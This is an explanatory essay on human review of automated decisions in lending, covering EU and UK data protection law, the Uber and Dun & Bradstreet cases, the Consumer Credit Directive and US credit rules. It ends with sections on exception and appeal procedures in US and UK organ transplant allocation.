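If the system were wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the same reviewers might be correcting every error. A low override rate can have other innocent explanations. The lender may send difficult applications to a separate team, leaving only the easy ones. Its staff may also correct false entries before the model calculates the score, preventing errors that reviewers would otherwise have to override. A low rate is a good reason to examine how the reviewers work, but it does not prove rubber-stamping.

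A high reversal rate does not prove that human review is meaningful. If 5% of 2,000 weekly results were wrong and reviewers reversed 5% of all results at random, they would change 100 files a week. On average, five of those changes would correct an error and 95 would make a right result wrong.

The error rate is hard to measure. A default does not show that the lender was wrong to lend, because some borrowers whose estimated risk is below the cut-off will default anyway. Refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender. An error is better defined as a result that a careful underwriter with the full and correct facts would not have reached.

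On that definition, the lender can draw a random sample of files and have experienced underwriters decide them again without knowing the score or the first result. If they disagree with the system in 10 of 200 files, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%. Even if the true rate were 2.4%, reviewers who change 0.2% of results would correct at most about 8% of errors. A sample of 200 files is therefore enough to show that these reviewers miss most of the system's errors, though not to measure its error rate precisely.

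### Two disputes about drivers

The best-known disputes about human involvement concern ride-hailing drivers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and said that employees in its risk team had looked at the cases. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had given no information about their qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

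In the second dispute, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026. The fine covers both unlawful automated decisions and a failure to tell drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

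Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes Uber as saying that its policies include human reviews. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

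Despite its size, the fine against Uber gives lenders limited guidance on when human review is inadequate. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority that worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not have to decide how much time or expertise a reviewer needs. The courts may have to decide that on appeal if they accept Uber's claim that people were involved.

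The Amsterdam ruling is more useful because Uber had named a team of reviewers and the court asked what they contributed. A lender that relies on its underwriters should expect the same questions about who they are, what they know and what they did in the case. It will need records to answer them, since the applicant can't find this out. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Netherlands, but its reasoning takes the same approach as WP251.

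Many of Uber's deactivations were temporary, but the authority that fined it still found that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through the platform in the meantime. A bank could face a similar argument if it automatically froze a customer's credit card on suspicion of fraud and had an employee review the case three days later. The customer's loss would usually be smaller than a driver's, so the bank would have a better case that the effect was not significant. That defence would be weaker for an automatic refusal of online credit, because the GDPR's recitals specifically mention such refusals.

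### Can a weak reviewer leave people worse off?

The protections for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender can therefore avoid them by adding a reviewer, and it has an incentive to choose the cheapest one the law will accept. The applicant would then lose the right to request human intervention, even though the reviewer may correct almost nothing.

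Some invented figures show how large the loss could be. Suppose that all 100 weekly errors in the example are wrongful refusals, of which the three hurried reviewers correct at most four. If the lender stopped using these reviewers and treated its refusals as automated, every refused applicant could ask for human intervention. If one in five of the wrongly refused applicants did so, and a reviewer with half an hour per file corrected three-quarters of those refusals, 15 errors would be corrected each week. Review on request would correct more errors than the hurried reviewers as long as more than about 5% of the wrongly refused applicants asked for it.

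Under WP251, these reviewers' involvement is a token gesture, so the refusals still count as automated and the applicants keep their rights. But an applicant who is told that "our underwriting team" considered the application has no reason to suspect that the review was a token one. Someone has to investigate to find out, and that can take years. The CNIL says that it received in 2020 the complaint that led to the Uber fine.

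People also keep their other data protection rights when a human decides. They can ask for the data the lender holds and have false entries corrected. This helps the man with the repaid debt more than it would help someone whose data are accurate but who has a good explanation for them. Neither right obliges the lender to reconsider the loan.

A more promising reply is that lawmakers can make some safeguards apply even when a person is involved. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person made the final decision. EU consumer credit law takes a similar approach to human intervention.

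The objection therefore gives good reason to change what triggers the safeguards, but little reason to do without reviewers. If every refused applicant could ask for a review, whether a person or an automated system made the first decision, a lender would gain nothing from a token reviewer. It would still have reason to employ a good one, who would catch some errors before they reached the applicant and so reduce complaints.

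### Where the reform of Article 22 stands

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. At present, when a lender relies on the contract exception, a critic can object that automating the decision was not necessary because an underwriter could have made it.

The Commission wanted to remove that objection. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft that marks changes to the proposal, reproduces the Commission's explanation that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation would have to use the least intrusive one. The Commission presented this as a clarification to give organisations more legal certainty.

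Critics saw a larger change. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argued that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. An online lender with no underwriters, for example, could say that its contracts require automated decisions because it has no other way of making them.

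The Commission's position has some merit. If lenders could automate refusals openly, they would have less reason to add token reviewers, and applicants would keep the right to human intervention. The UK has largely taken this approach. But Domínguez de Olazábal's objection still holds for applicants who would rather have a person make the initial decision, since most people who are refused may never ask for a review.

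The member states' first draft, dated 20 February 2026, appears to have dropped the change. *Datenschutz-Reform*, a netzpolitik.org article, reported that the draft would keep the ban on fully automated decisions, but called it only a first signal because the member states still had to discuss it.

The effect of the negotiating mandate of 21 October 2026 on Article 22 is less certain. Neither the summary by the Society for Computers & Law nor Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists a change to the article among the mandate's amendments to the GDPR. This suggests the member states did not change it, but a short summary can easily omit a small amendment.

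European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes how a provision on using personal data for AI remained in the February draft, was reduced to a recital in May and returned as a full article in September. The wording on Article 22 could also have changed between February and October. The authoritative text is the Council's mandate, which TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* identifies as document 14756/26.

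As of 24 November 2026, Parliament had still not taken a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites noyb, a privacy group that opposes much of the package. According to noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the existing ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

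## Asking a person to look again at a refused loan

When a lender's system refuses a loan without meaningful human involvement, an applicant in the EU or the UK can ask for human intervention. Someone with the power to change the decision must then look at it again, but the lender does not have to grant the loan.

The most detailed account of the procedure is the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance. The ICO points out that when people challenge a decision, they may in effect make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome at the same time. An applicant therefore doesn't need to know the legal names of these rights. An email saying "this is wrong, please check it" should be enough to start the process.

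### From the refusal to the reply

When the lender refuses the man with the repaid debt through its website, it should tell him how he can challenge the decision. It must also explain how it reached this particular decision, and the ICO does not accept a repeat of the general description in the privacy notice. For a loan, the ICO suggests a person may need to know what data the system processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the result.

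When a lender refuses a man a loan mainly because his record wrongly shows an open debt, his ability to contest the decision depends on the explanation he gets. If the lender writes that its system estimated his risk as too high, mainly because of the debt, and that a credit reference agency reported it, he knows at once what is wrong and who supplied the information. If the lender writes only that he did not meet its lending criteria, he doesn't know what to challenge.

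Next the applicant gives his side of the case, sending a bank statement that shows the final repayment and a letter from the earlier lender closing the account. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider this new evidence together with all the data the system used, and the lender to record how she carried out the review. Otherwise she must meet much the same conditions as a person involved in the original decision. Spot checks by the lender's own staff do not satisfy the duty, because the applicant has to be able to start the review himself.

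The reviewer can now correct the entry in the lender's copy of the file and run the model again. His estimated risk falls from 9% to 6.8%, below the 8% cut-off, and she approves the loan. A new estimate of 8.4% would have shown that the debt was not the only obstacle. She would then have had to assess the rest of the file herself, because correcting an entry and passing on whatever the model returns produces a second automated decision.

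The lender must act on his request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or he has made several, but it must tell him about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. The GDPR sets the same limits in the EU. Someone who needs the money for a car repair may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price by the time a correct answer arrives.

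Lenders have little commercial reason to do better than the law requires. Using the figures in the first section, a loan at 6.8% risk has an expected profit of about £30 (0.932 × £200 − 0.068 × £2,300). If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs £20, the lender gains £10 when she finds an error like this one and loses £20 when she confirms a refusal. It would lose money overall unless at least two in three requests succeeded.

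### What the reviewer can change

How much a review can achieve depends on why the system refused the loan.

| Reason for the refusal | What a reviewer can usually do |
|---|---|
| The file shows a debt that the applicant has repaid | Correct the lender's copy, recalculate the score and alert the agency |
| The file leaves out income, such as a second job | Check the payslips and add the income |
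| The applicant missed payments during a hospital stay | Weigh the explanation, if the lender allows overrides |
| A policy rule leaves room for judgement, such as "no unexplained arrears" | Decide whether the rule covers this case |
| A fixed policy rule excludes anyone with a recent bankruptcy | Check that the bankruptcy is recent and belongs to this person |
| The model gives a true fact a large weight | Report the problem, but not change the weight |
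| The estimated risk is just above the cut-off | Approve an exception, if she has the authority, but not move the cut-off |

The same weights and cut-off apply to every applicant. If a reviewer changed a weight for one of them, people with identical records would receive different scores depending on whether they had complained. The reviewer can still override one applicant's refusal, but the next applicant with the same record will also be refused.

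If the man's debt really were open, his file would be accurate and the estimate would remain 9%. He could then succeed only by giving the reviewer relevant information that was missing from the model's data, such as that he had just started a permanent job. Even a good argument that the 8% limit is too strict would not help him, because managers, not the reviewer, set the limit.

Reviews can still lead to changes in the rule if the lender collects the results and someone with power to change the model reads them. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results because, if reviewers regularly reverse challenged decisions, the system may have a fault. A lender that treats each reversal as a closed complaint will miss such faults.

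### Why contesting a refusal needs an explanation

A credit model may use dozens of facts, and an applicant who does not know which of them counted against him has to guess. If the problem was a debt, he might still assume that his income was too low and send six months of payslips. The reviewer would find that the model had used the correct income, and would confirm the refusal without learning about the debt.

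A bank automatically rejected a Berlin man's application for a credit card. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring but would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit (2023), the city's data protection commissioner, fined the bank. She found that he could not meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case.

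Applicants can also use information about the system before they apply. Mike describes how the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna, an online payment and credit company, in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information. The authority also wanted it to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. A person with a recent bankruptcy could then avoid a pointless application. Such a notice would not help the man with the repaid debt, because he did not know that his file contained an open debt.

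### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the judgment on the Austrian mobile phone contract mentioned earlier, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a company must disclose. The contract would have cost the customer, CK, €10 a month, and the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria supplied the automated credit assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of CK. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". The information she received suggested very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. An Austrian court found against the company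 in October 2019.

Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

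The CJEU, by contrast, held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The company must explain its model even if the model is complicated.

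The Court derived this right from the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. Dun & Bradstreet therefore also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had given CK.

The judgment suggests that a court could find an explanation sufficient if the company tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The lender could write to the man with the repaid debt: "If our records had not shown this debt as open, we would have estimated your risk at 6.8% and accepted you." He could then see what evidence to send without having to understand logarithms.

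Such a statement can be true but useless. Suppose that every additional £1,000 of annual income lowers the sum in his formula by 0.02. An extra £7,000 a year would lower it by 0.14, enough to bring him under the cut-off. If the lender told him only this, he would conclude that he earned too little and never look for the false entry. The lender should mention the facts that counted most against him, not just the change its software finds first.

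Machine learning adds another difficulty. Mike describes programs that explain a complex model by approximating how it behaves for applicants similar to the one refused. The approximation may rank the factors differently from the model, in which case the lender would be explaining a procedure it had not applied. A lender that wants to be sure of meeting the Court's standard can use a model simple enough to explain directly, or test the approximation by changing the facts cited in the explanation and checking that the model's result changes as the explanation implies.

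### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

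Companies have some reason to worry about disclosure. A logistic model that uses 20 facts has 20 weights and a constant. A rival could calculate all 21 numbers if it obtained the exact estimates and underlying facts for 21 suitably different applicants. But an explanation to one man about one debt reveals very little of the formula, and the lender can round the figures it gives him.

The procedure works reasonably well for a false entry, since the man needs to know only that the debt counted and that it made the difference. It works less well for someone who suspects a fault in the rule. To show that a model gives unjustified weight to frequent changes of address, for example, a person would need to know the weight or see results for many applicants, and this is the information a company will most want to protect. Mike makes the related criticism that selective disclosure may leave people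 unable to check the output for bias or error. The authority or court can check it for them, but only if it has the staff and the time.

### If the lender still refuses

An applicant who thinks the review was poor can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation if a breach of data protection law has harmed them. In the UK, a consumer can also complain to the lender and then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use. The ombudsman can examine whether the lender treated the applicant fairly and used correct information, but generally lets the lender decide whom to lend to.

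An authority can punish a lender without helping the applicant borrow. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. According to the commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's system had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good creditworthiness, and the company had not given them adequate information when they asked why. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted the fine.

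The refusals look wrong because the customers had good credit, but the company broke the law by failing to explain them. The fine shows that a lender can be liable for explaining a refusal badly when asked, however good its model is. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the customers received their cards.

Court claims are slow. CK won in 2019 and was still trying to enforce that ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later. The contract would have cost her €10 a month. Few people would go to court over a contract that small, so most applicants depend on the lender's first reply.

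### The Consumer Credit Directive

Under the GDPR, an applicant loses the right to human intervention if an underwriter was meaningfully involved in the refusal. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, removes that condition. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Because the article omits the word "solely", an applicant can ask for human intervention if a computed score formed part of the assessment, even if an underwriter spent an hour on the file.

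The directive defines human intervention more broadly than the ICO does. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, divides the directive's definition into three safeguards: an explanation, a chance for consumers to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible and cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also tell the consumer that it was, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

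This answers much of the previous section's objection to token reviewers. The review may well be more useful after a careful human decision than after a careless one, but the applicant does not have to prove how carefully the underwriter read the file.

A reviewer cannot, however, approve a loan while leaving a negative assessment in place, because Article 18(6) allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. She must first find that the assessment was wrong or incomplete, as she could for the man with the repaid debt. Article 18 also requires lenders to use accurate information about income and expenses, and forbids them to base the assessment exclusively on credit history. An applicant whose lender looked only at an agency's payment record would have a strong argument for a new assessment.

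Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not describe the reviewer. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU requires lenders to demonstrate their staff's knowledge and competence at company level, and lets member states decide whether to set requirements for individual employees. A lender could meet this requirement and still assign reviews to someone who cannot interpret the score. The directive covers only consumer credit, so small businesses cannot rely on it, and it excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

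Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Most missed the first deadline. MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026) reported on 30 January that the European Commission had given those countries two months to respond. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 of them, every member state except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

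The list shows states that had not notified complete laws at that time, so it may overstate how many had done nothing. It includes France, but Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* records that France fully implemented the directive in September 2025. Ireland was further behind. A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, wrote after the 2025 deadline that the government had not yet published its legislation.

These delays affect applicants because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private lender until it is part of national law. In a country that is late, an applicant can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state. Applicants can still use the right under the GDPR, but only against a solely automated decision.

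### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a refused borrower the right to ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the borrower considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 does not provide a reviewer. It also applies only where EU law does not already give the person the same right, so it will add little for consumers whose country has implemented the Consumer Credit Directive. It could help applicants outside that directive, such as someone refused a mortgage. Its start date could be disputed, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not Article 86. Since the article applies only to high-risk systems, a lender might claim that nobody can rely on it before those duties begin in December 2027.

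### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

US federal law gives refused applicants strong rights to reasons and corrections, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The regulation that implements the Act does not allow a lender to give as its only reason that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

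The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the credit reporting agency's record. A lender that refuses an application because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. If the applicant disputes information in the report, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

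Under these rules, the man with the repaid debt would get a notice pointing to the debt, and he could send the agency his proof of repayment. But correcting the record would not reopen his application. Neither Act, nor any general federal rule, entitles him to have a person at the lender reconsider the refusal. Some lenders reconsider applications voluntarily. Otherwise he would have to apply again, and the same system would decide.

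When a false entry caused the refusal, the US approach may work almost as well as a review, since the model will probably accept the applicant once the entry is corrected. An applicant with an accurate file and a good explanation for what it shows is worse off, because there is nothing to correct and nobody at the lender has to listen to the explanation.

| Rule | When the right applies | Explanation or reasons | Right to a human reviewer |
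|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, and its UK replacement | A significant decision is solely automated | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Automated processing forms part of the credit assessment | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision is based on a high-risk system's output | Yes | No |
| US federal law | A lender refuses credit | Yes | No |

### How often people ask and succeed

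Nobody seems to collect figures on how many refused borrowers request human intervention under data protection law. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what the new UK guidance will cost and achieve, discusses the time organisations may spend on requests but does not estimate how many they receive or how many succeed.

A survey about AI gives some idea of how few people the UK right may reach. In 2024, 75% of UK financial firms reported using AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making. Only 2% of these automated uses were fully autonomous. Because the survey was about AI, it may miss ordinary scorecards, and "fully autonomous" is not the legal test. The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their systems as decision support, which puts them outside the UK right if their staff are meaningfully involved.

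The best-known figures on appeals concern businesses. From 2011 the largest UK banks ran an appeals process for firms with a turnover of up to £25 million, and an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, reported on it annually. In the first year, the banks reversed roughly 40% of the refusals that firms appealed against. The process covered refusals by bank managers as well as by automated systems. A reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been wrong, because a bank could agree to a loan on appeal after the firm supplied new accounts or offered more security.

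The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes the share of complaints it upholds for each type of product. Its figures for loans and credit cards combine complaints about refusals with complaints from borrowers who say the lender should never have lent to them. A high figure could therefore mean lenders lent too readily.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

People who appeal a refused loan are unlikely to be a representative sample of everyone refused, so a 40% overturn rate on appeal does not mean that 40% of all refusals were wrong.

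Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 500 of those refusals (5%) are wrong. Many of the wrongly refused applicants know something is wrong, so 12% of them appeal, compared with 1% of the 9,500 correctly refused applicants. The lender receives 60 appeals from the first group and 95 from the second. If its reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will overturn 60 of the 155 refusals, or 39%. This overturn rate is almost eight times the 5% error rate, and the other 440 wrongly refused applicants do not appeal.

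With perfect reviewers, the relationship is:

V / (1 − V) = e / (1 − e) × a / b

Here V is the share of appeals that succeed, e is the share of all refusals that are wrong, a is the chance that a wrongly refused person appeals, and b is the chance that a rightly refused person does. If V is 40%, e is about 5% when the wrongly refused are twelve times as likely to appeal as the rightly refused, 40% when both groups are equally likely to appeal, and 57% when the wrongly refused are half as likely.

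When a lender gives no useful reasons for a refusal, applicants with false entries in their credit files do not learn of the errors, so they may not appeal. Applicants who know the rules well, meanwhile, may appeal against a correct refusal in the hope of a lenient reviewer. Better explanations could therefore raise the share of reviewed refusals that are overturned, without any change in the quality of the original decisions. A lender could also lower that share by employing reviewers who confirm every refusal.

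Appeals still help lenders find the causes of errors. If 25 of the 60 successful applicants had the same kind of outdated entry from the same agency, the lender could search its other refusals for that kind of entry and reopen the affected cases without waiting for anyone to ask.

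## Exceptions, appeals and overrides in organ allocation

Unlike a lender, a transplant service cannot reopen a decision a month later. Surgeons usually aim to transplant a liver kept on ice within about 12 hours, and a heart within about four. Machines that pump fluid through an organ can extend these limits, but once a patient has received a liver, nobody can take it back and give it to someone else. People therefore have to intervene before the operation, and any help they give one patient puts others on the list at a disadvantage.

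### One liver and five patients

In this invented example, five patients are waiting for a liver. A system ranks them by estimated risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The woman from the first section is fourth because the score omits a dangerous feature of her illness.

| Place | Patient | Estimated risk of death within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% |
| 2 | B | 30% |
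| 3 | C | 25% |
| 4 | The woman | 20%, but her doctors believe it is 45% |
| 5 | E | 10% |

Suppose only one liver arrives in those three months and a transplant removes the risk entirely. If her doctors are right and A receives the liver, the expected number of deaths among the other four is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 1.10. If she receives it instead, the expected number is 1.05. The exception removes her 45% risk but lowers expected deaths by only 0.05, because A does not get the liver.

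If her doctors are wrong and her risk is 20%, giving her the liver raises the expected number of deaths from 0.85 to 1.05. The harm from a wrong exception is four times the benefit from a right one, so a panel should grant the exception only if it is more than 80% sure that her doctors are right. If her doctors put her risk at 70%, the panel would need to be only more than 40% sure.

When an exception moves a patient up the waiting list, the person who loses out may be someone further down. Suppose the exception places her ahead of A, B and C, who were next in line. If three livers arrive in quick succession, A and B still get one, but C does not. C will probably never learn that the exception is why he missed out, and nobody represents him when the panel considers her case.

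### Hearts transplanted before the review

The US heart allocation system sorts adults into six levels of urgency, called statuses. A hospital can request an exception for a patient who does not meet the standard criteria for a higher status. The patient gets the higher status immediately, and a regional board reviews the request later.

Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 11,508 adults whose hospitals requested status exceptions between October 2018 and May 2025. Of these, 3,007 (26%) received a heart before the boards had received the request. The boards later denied the requests for 174 of these 3,007 patients.

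The researchers could reconstruct the list for the donor heart in 163 of those 174 transplants. They estimated that 11,374 other candidates, about 70 per heart, would have ranked higher without the denied exceptions. Each heart could have gone to only one candidate, so at most 163 people missed out on a heart in this way. Some of the 174 recipients might also have qualified under the standard criteria if their doctors had known to record more test results.

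The best argument for late review is that some patients cannot wait several days for a board to vote. Ahn and colleagues reply that only 1.1% of the patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received the request. But this figure doesn't show how many would have died while waiting at their old status, because the patients already had the higher status and a quarter of them received a heart in that time.

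### Exception scores for US livers

The US reviews most requests for exceptions in liver allocation in advance. The MELD score used to rank patients measures how badly the liver is working, but it can miss other dangers. A patient with liver cancer, for example, may have fairly good blood results while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. For such a patient, the hospital can request an exception score, which replaces the calculated MELD score in the ranking.

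Software approves some MELD exception requests without a reviewer. According to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a news item from a Pittsburgh hospital group, patients with any of nine diagnoses can get automatic approval if they meet set clinical criteria. Hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, is one of them. Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board.

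The board replaced 11 regional boards in 2019. According to UNOS, the non-profit organisation that has run the US transplant network under a federal contract, five volunteer transplant doctors read the file without learning the patient's name, the hospital or the region. Four must vote in favour for approval, and anyone who votes against must explain why.

A hospital can appeal up to three times. The same five reviewers consider the first appeal, so the hospital can answer their objections, whereas few people refused credit can question the person who refused them. A separate team of nine hears the second appeal by conference call, which the hospital's doctors can join to discuss the case. The third goes to the network's liver committee.

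Most patients with a standard exception get a score three points below the median MELD score of recent transplant recipients near the donor's hospital. The same patient would get 28 points for a liver from an area where the median is 31, but 26 where it is 29. Until June 2022, the calculation used the area around the patient's hospital instead, so two equally ill patients at neighbouring hospitals could have different scores for the same liver.

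Schumacher (2025), in *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report*, counted 10,126 new exception requests between June 2022 and June 2024. Hospitals must also renew an exception every 90 days, which added about 10,800 requests. The overall approval rate for new requests was 80.4%, but this includes 3,058 requests that software approved. Human reviewers received 7,005 new requests, approving about 74% and denying 23%, with large differences between the three specialist boards.

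| Board | New requests it received | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with liver cancer | 4,431 | 82.7% | 14.5% |
| Adults with other diagnoses | 1,490 | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| Children | 1,084 | 67.0% | 30.2% |

If the reviewers miss a 21-day deadline, the patient gets the requested score. This happened with only four of the 10,126 new requests, so missed deadlines do not explain the high approval rate.

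Whether reviewers make the right decisions is harder to establish. UPMC summarises an analysis of 4,179 liver cancer requests that went to human reviewers. Patients whose requests failed had much more of a blood marker for aggressive cancer (44.9 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 15.5) and slightly more and larger tumours. Scott Biggins, one of the researchers, concluded that reviewers were still assessing complicated cases appropriately. He chairs the network's liver committee, so he is judging a system he helps to run. The averages suggest that reviewers read the files, but a better test would be to send a sample of old files to a new panel and see how often it agreed.

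### Are the exceptions fair?

Exceptions have distorted the liver waiting list before. In 2002 the US began giving extra points to patients with liver cancer, and *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* cites studies suggesting that these patients then had too much priority. The paper also reports that the network responded in October 2015 by introducing a six-month wait before the extra points and capping the score at 34. *Fair is fair*, an ethics article from 2017, cites a study of almost 79,000 patients from 2005 to 2012, which found that regions with the least severe shortage of livers had the largest share of patients with exception points. One would expect the opposite if doctors used exceptions only to help patients survive a long wait.

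The newer figures are more balanced. Schumacher found that about 18 patients without an exception died or became too ill for a transplant per 100 patient-years of waiting, and the rates for patients with exceptions were almost the same. Transplant rates differed much more. Patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer received 178 transplants per 100 patient-years of active waiting, compared with 132 for patients without exceptions and 97 for those with liver cancer exceptions. The first group may need faster transplants to keep their death rate level with everyone else's, or they may have too much priority. The death rate on the list is consistent with both explanations.

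Goyes, Nsubuga and colleagues (2021), in *Race/Ethnicity Is Not Independently Associated with Risk of Adverse Waitlist Removal*, examined 2,311 patients with liver cancer and found no independent link between race and leaving the list because of a bad outcome. All of the patients were already listed and had received exception points. The result is reassuring about what happened to them afterwards, but the study could not test whether some doctors were less likely to request an exception for a Black patient.

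Whether a request is approved also depends on how well the doctor argues for it. Perito, Braun and colleagues read 1,272 written requests for children from 2009 to 2014, before the national board existed. Doctors most often argued that the child was failing to grow or was at risk of dying, and both arguments were associated with approval. These are good medical reasons, but a hospital that knows which arguments succeed has an advantage over one that rarely writes such requests.

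Patients who register at two hospitals make it possible to check whether exception scores are consistent. In September 2025 the US network's liver review subcommittee discussed a complaint that such patients could receive a different score at each hospital (OPTN, 2025). The patient's illness is the same, so any difference on the same day must come from the requests or the reviewers. One complaint does not show how common this is, but the network could find out by comparing the scores of all its double-registered patients.

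### The UK panel for patients outside the criteria

The UK's National Appeals Panel decides whether a patient who does not meet the standard criteria can join the liver transplant waiting list. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 149 appeals that hospitals made between 2011 and 2020.

Each of the UK's seven liver transplant centres has one vote on the appeals panel, but a centre cannot vote on its own appeal. An appeal succeeds if at least four centres vote for it. The chair checks whether an appeal is eligible and does not normally vote. The panel considers whether the patient has a better than even chance of living for five years with an acceptable quality of life, how likely they are to die within a year without a transplant, and whether a transplant would relieve severe suffering that other treatment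 cannot.

The panel has five working days for an ordinary appeal. When a patient may die within days, the centres have 12 hours to respond, and the appeal succeeds if four agree or if no more than two object. This urgent procedure could be a compromise for the US heart system, because the patient gets a fast decision and colleagues still see the case before the operation.

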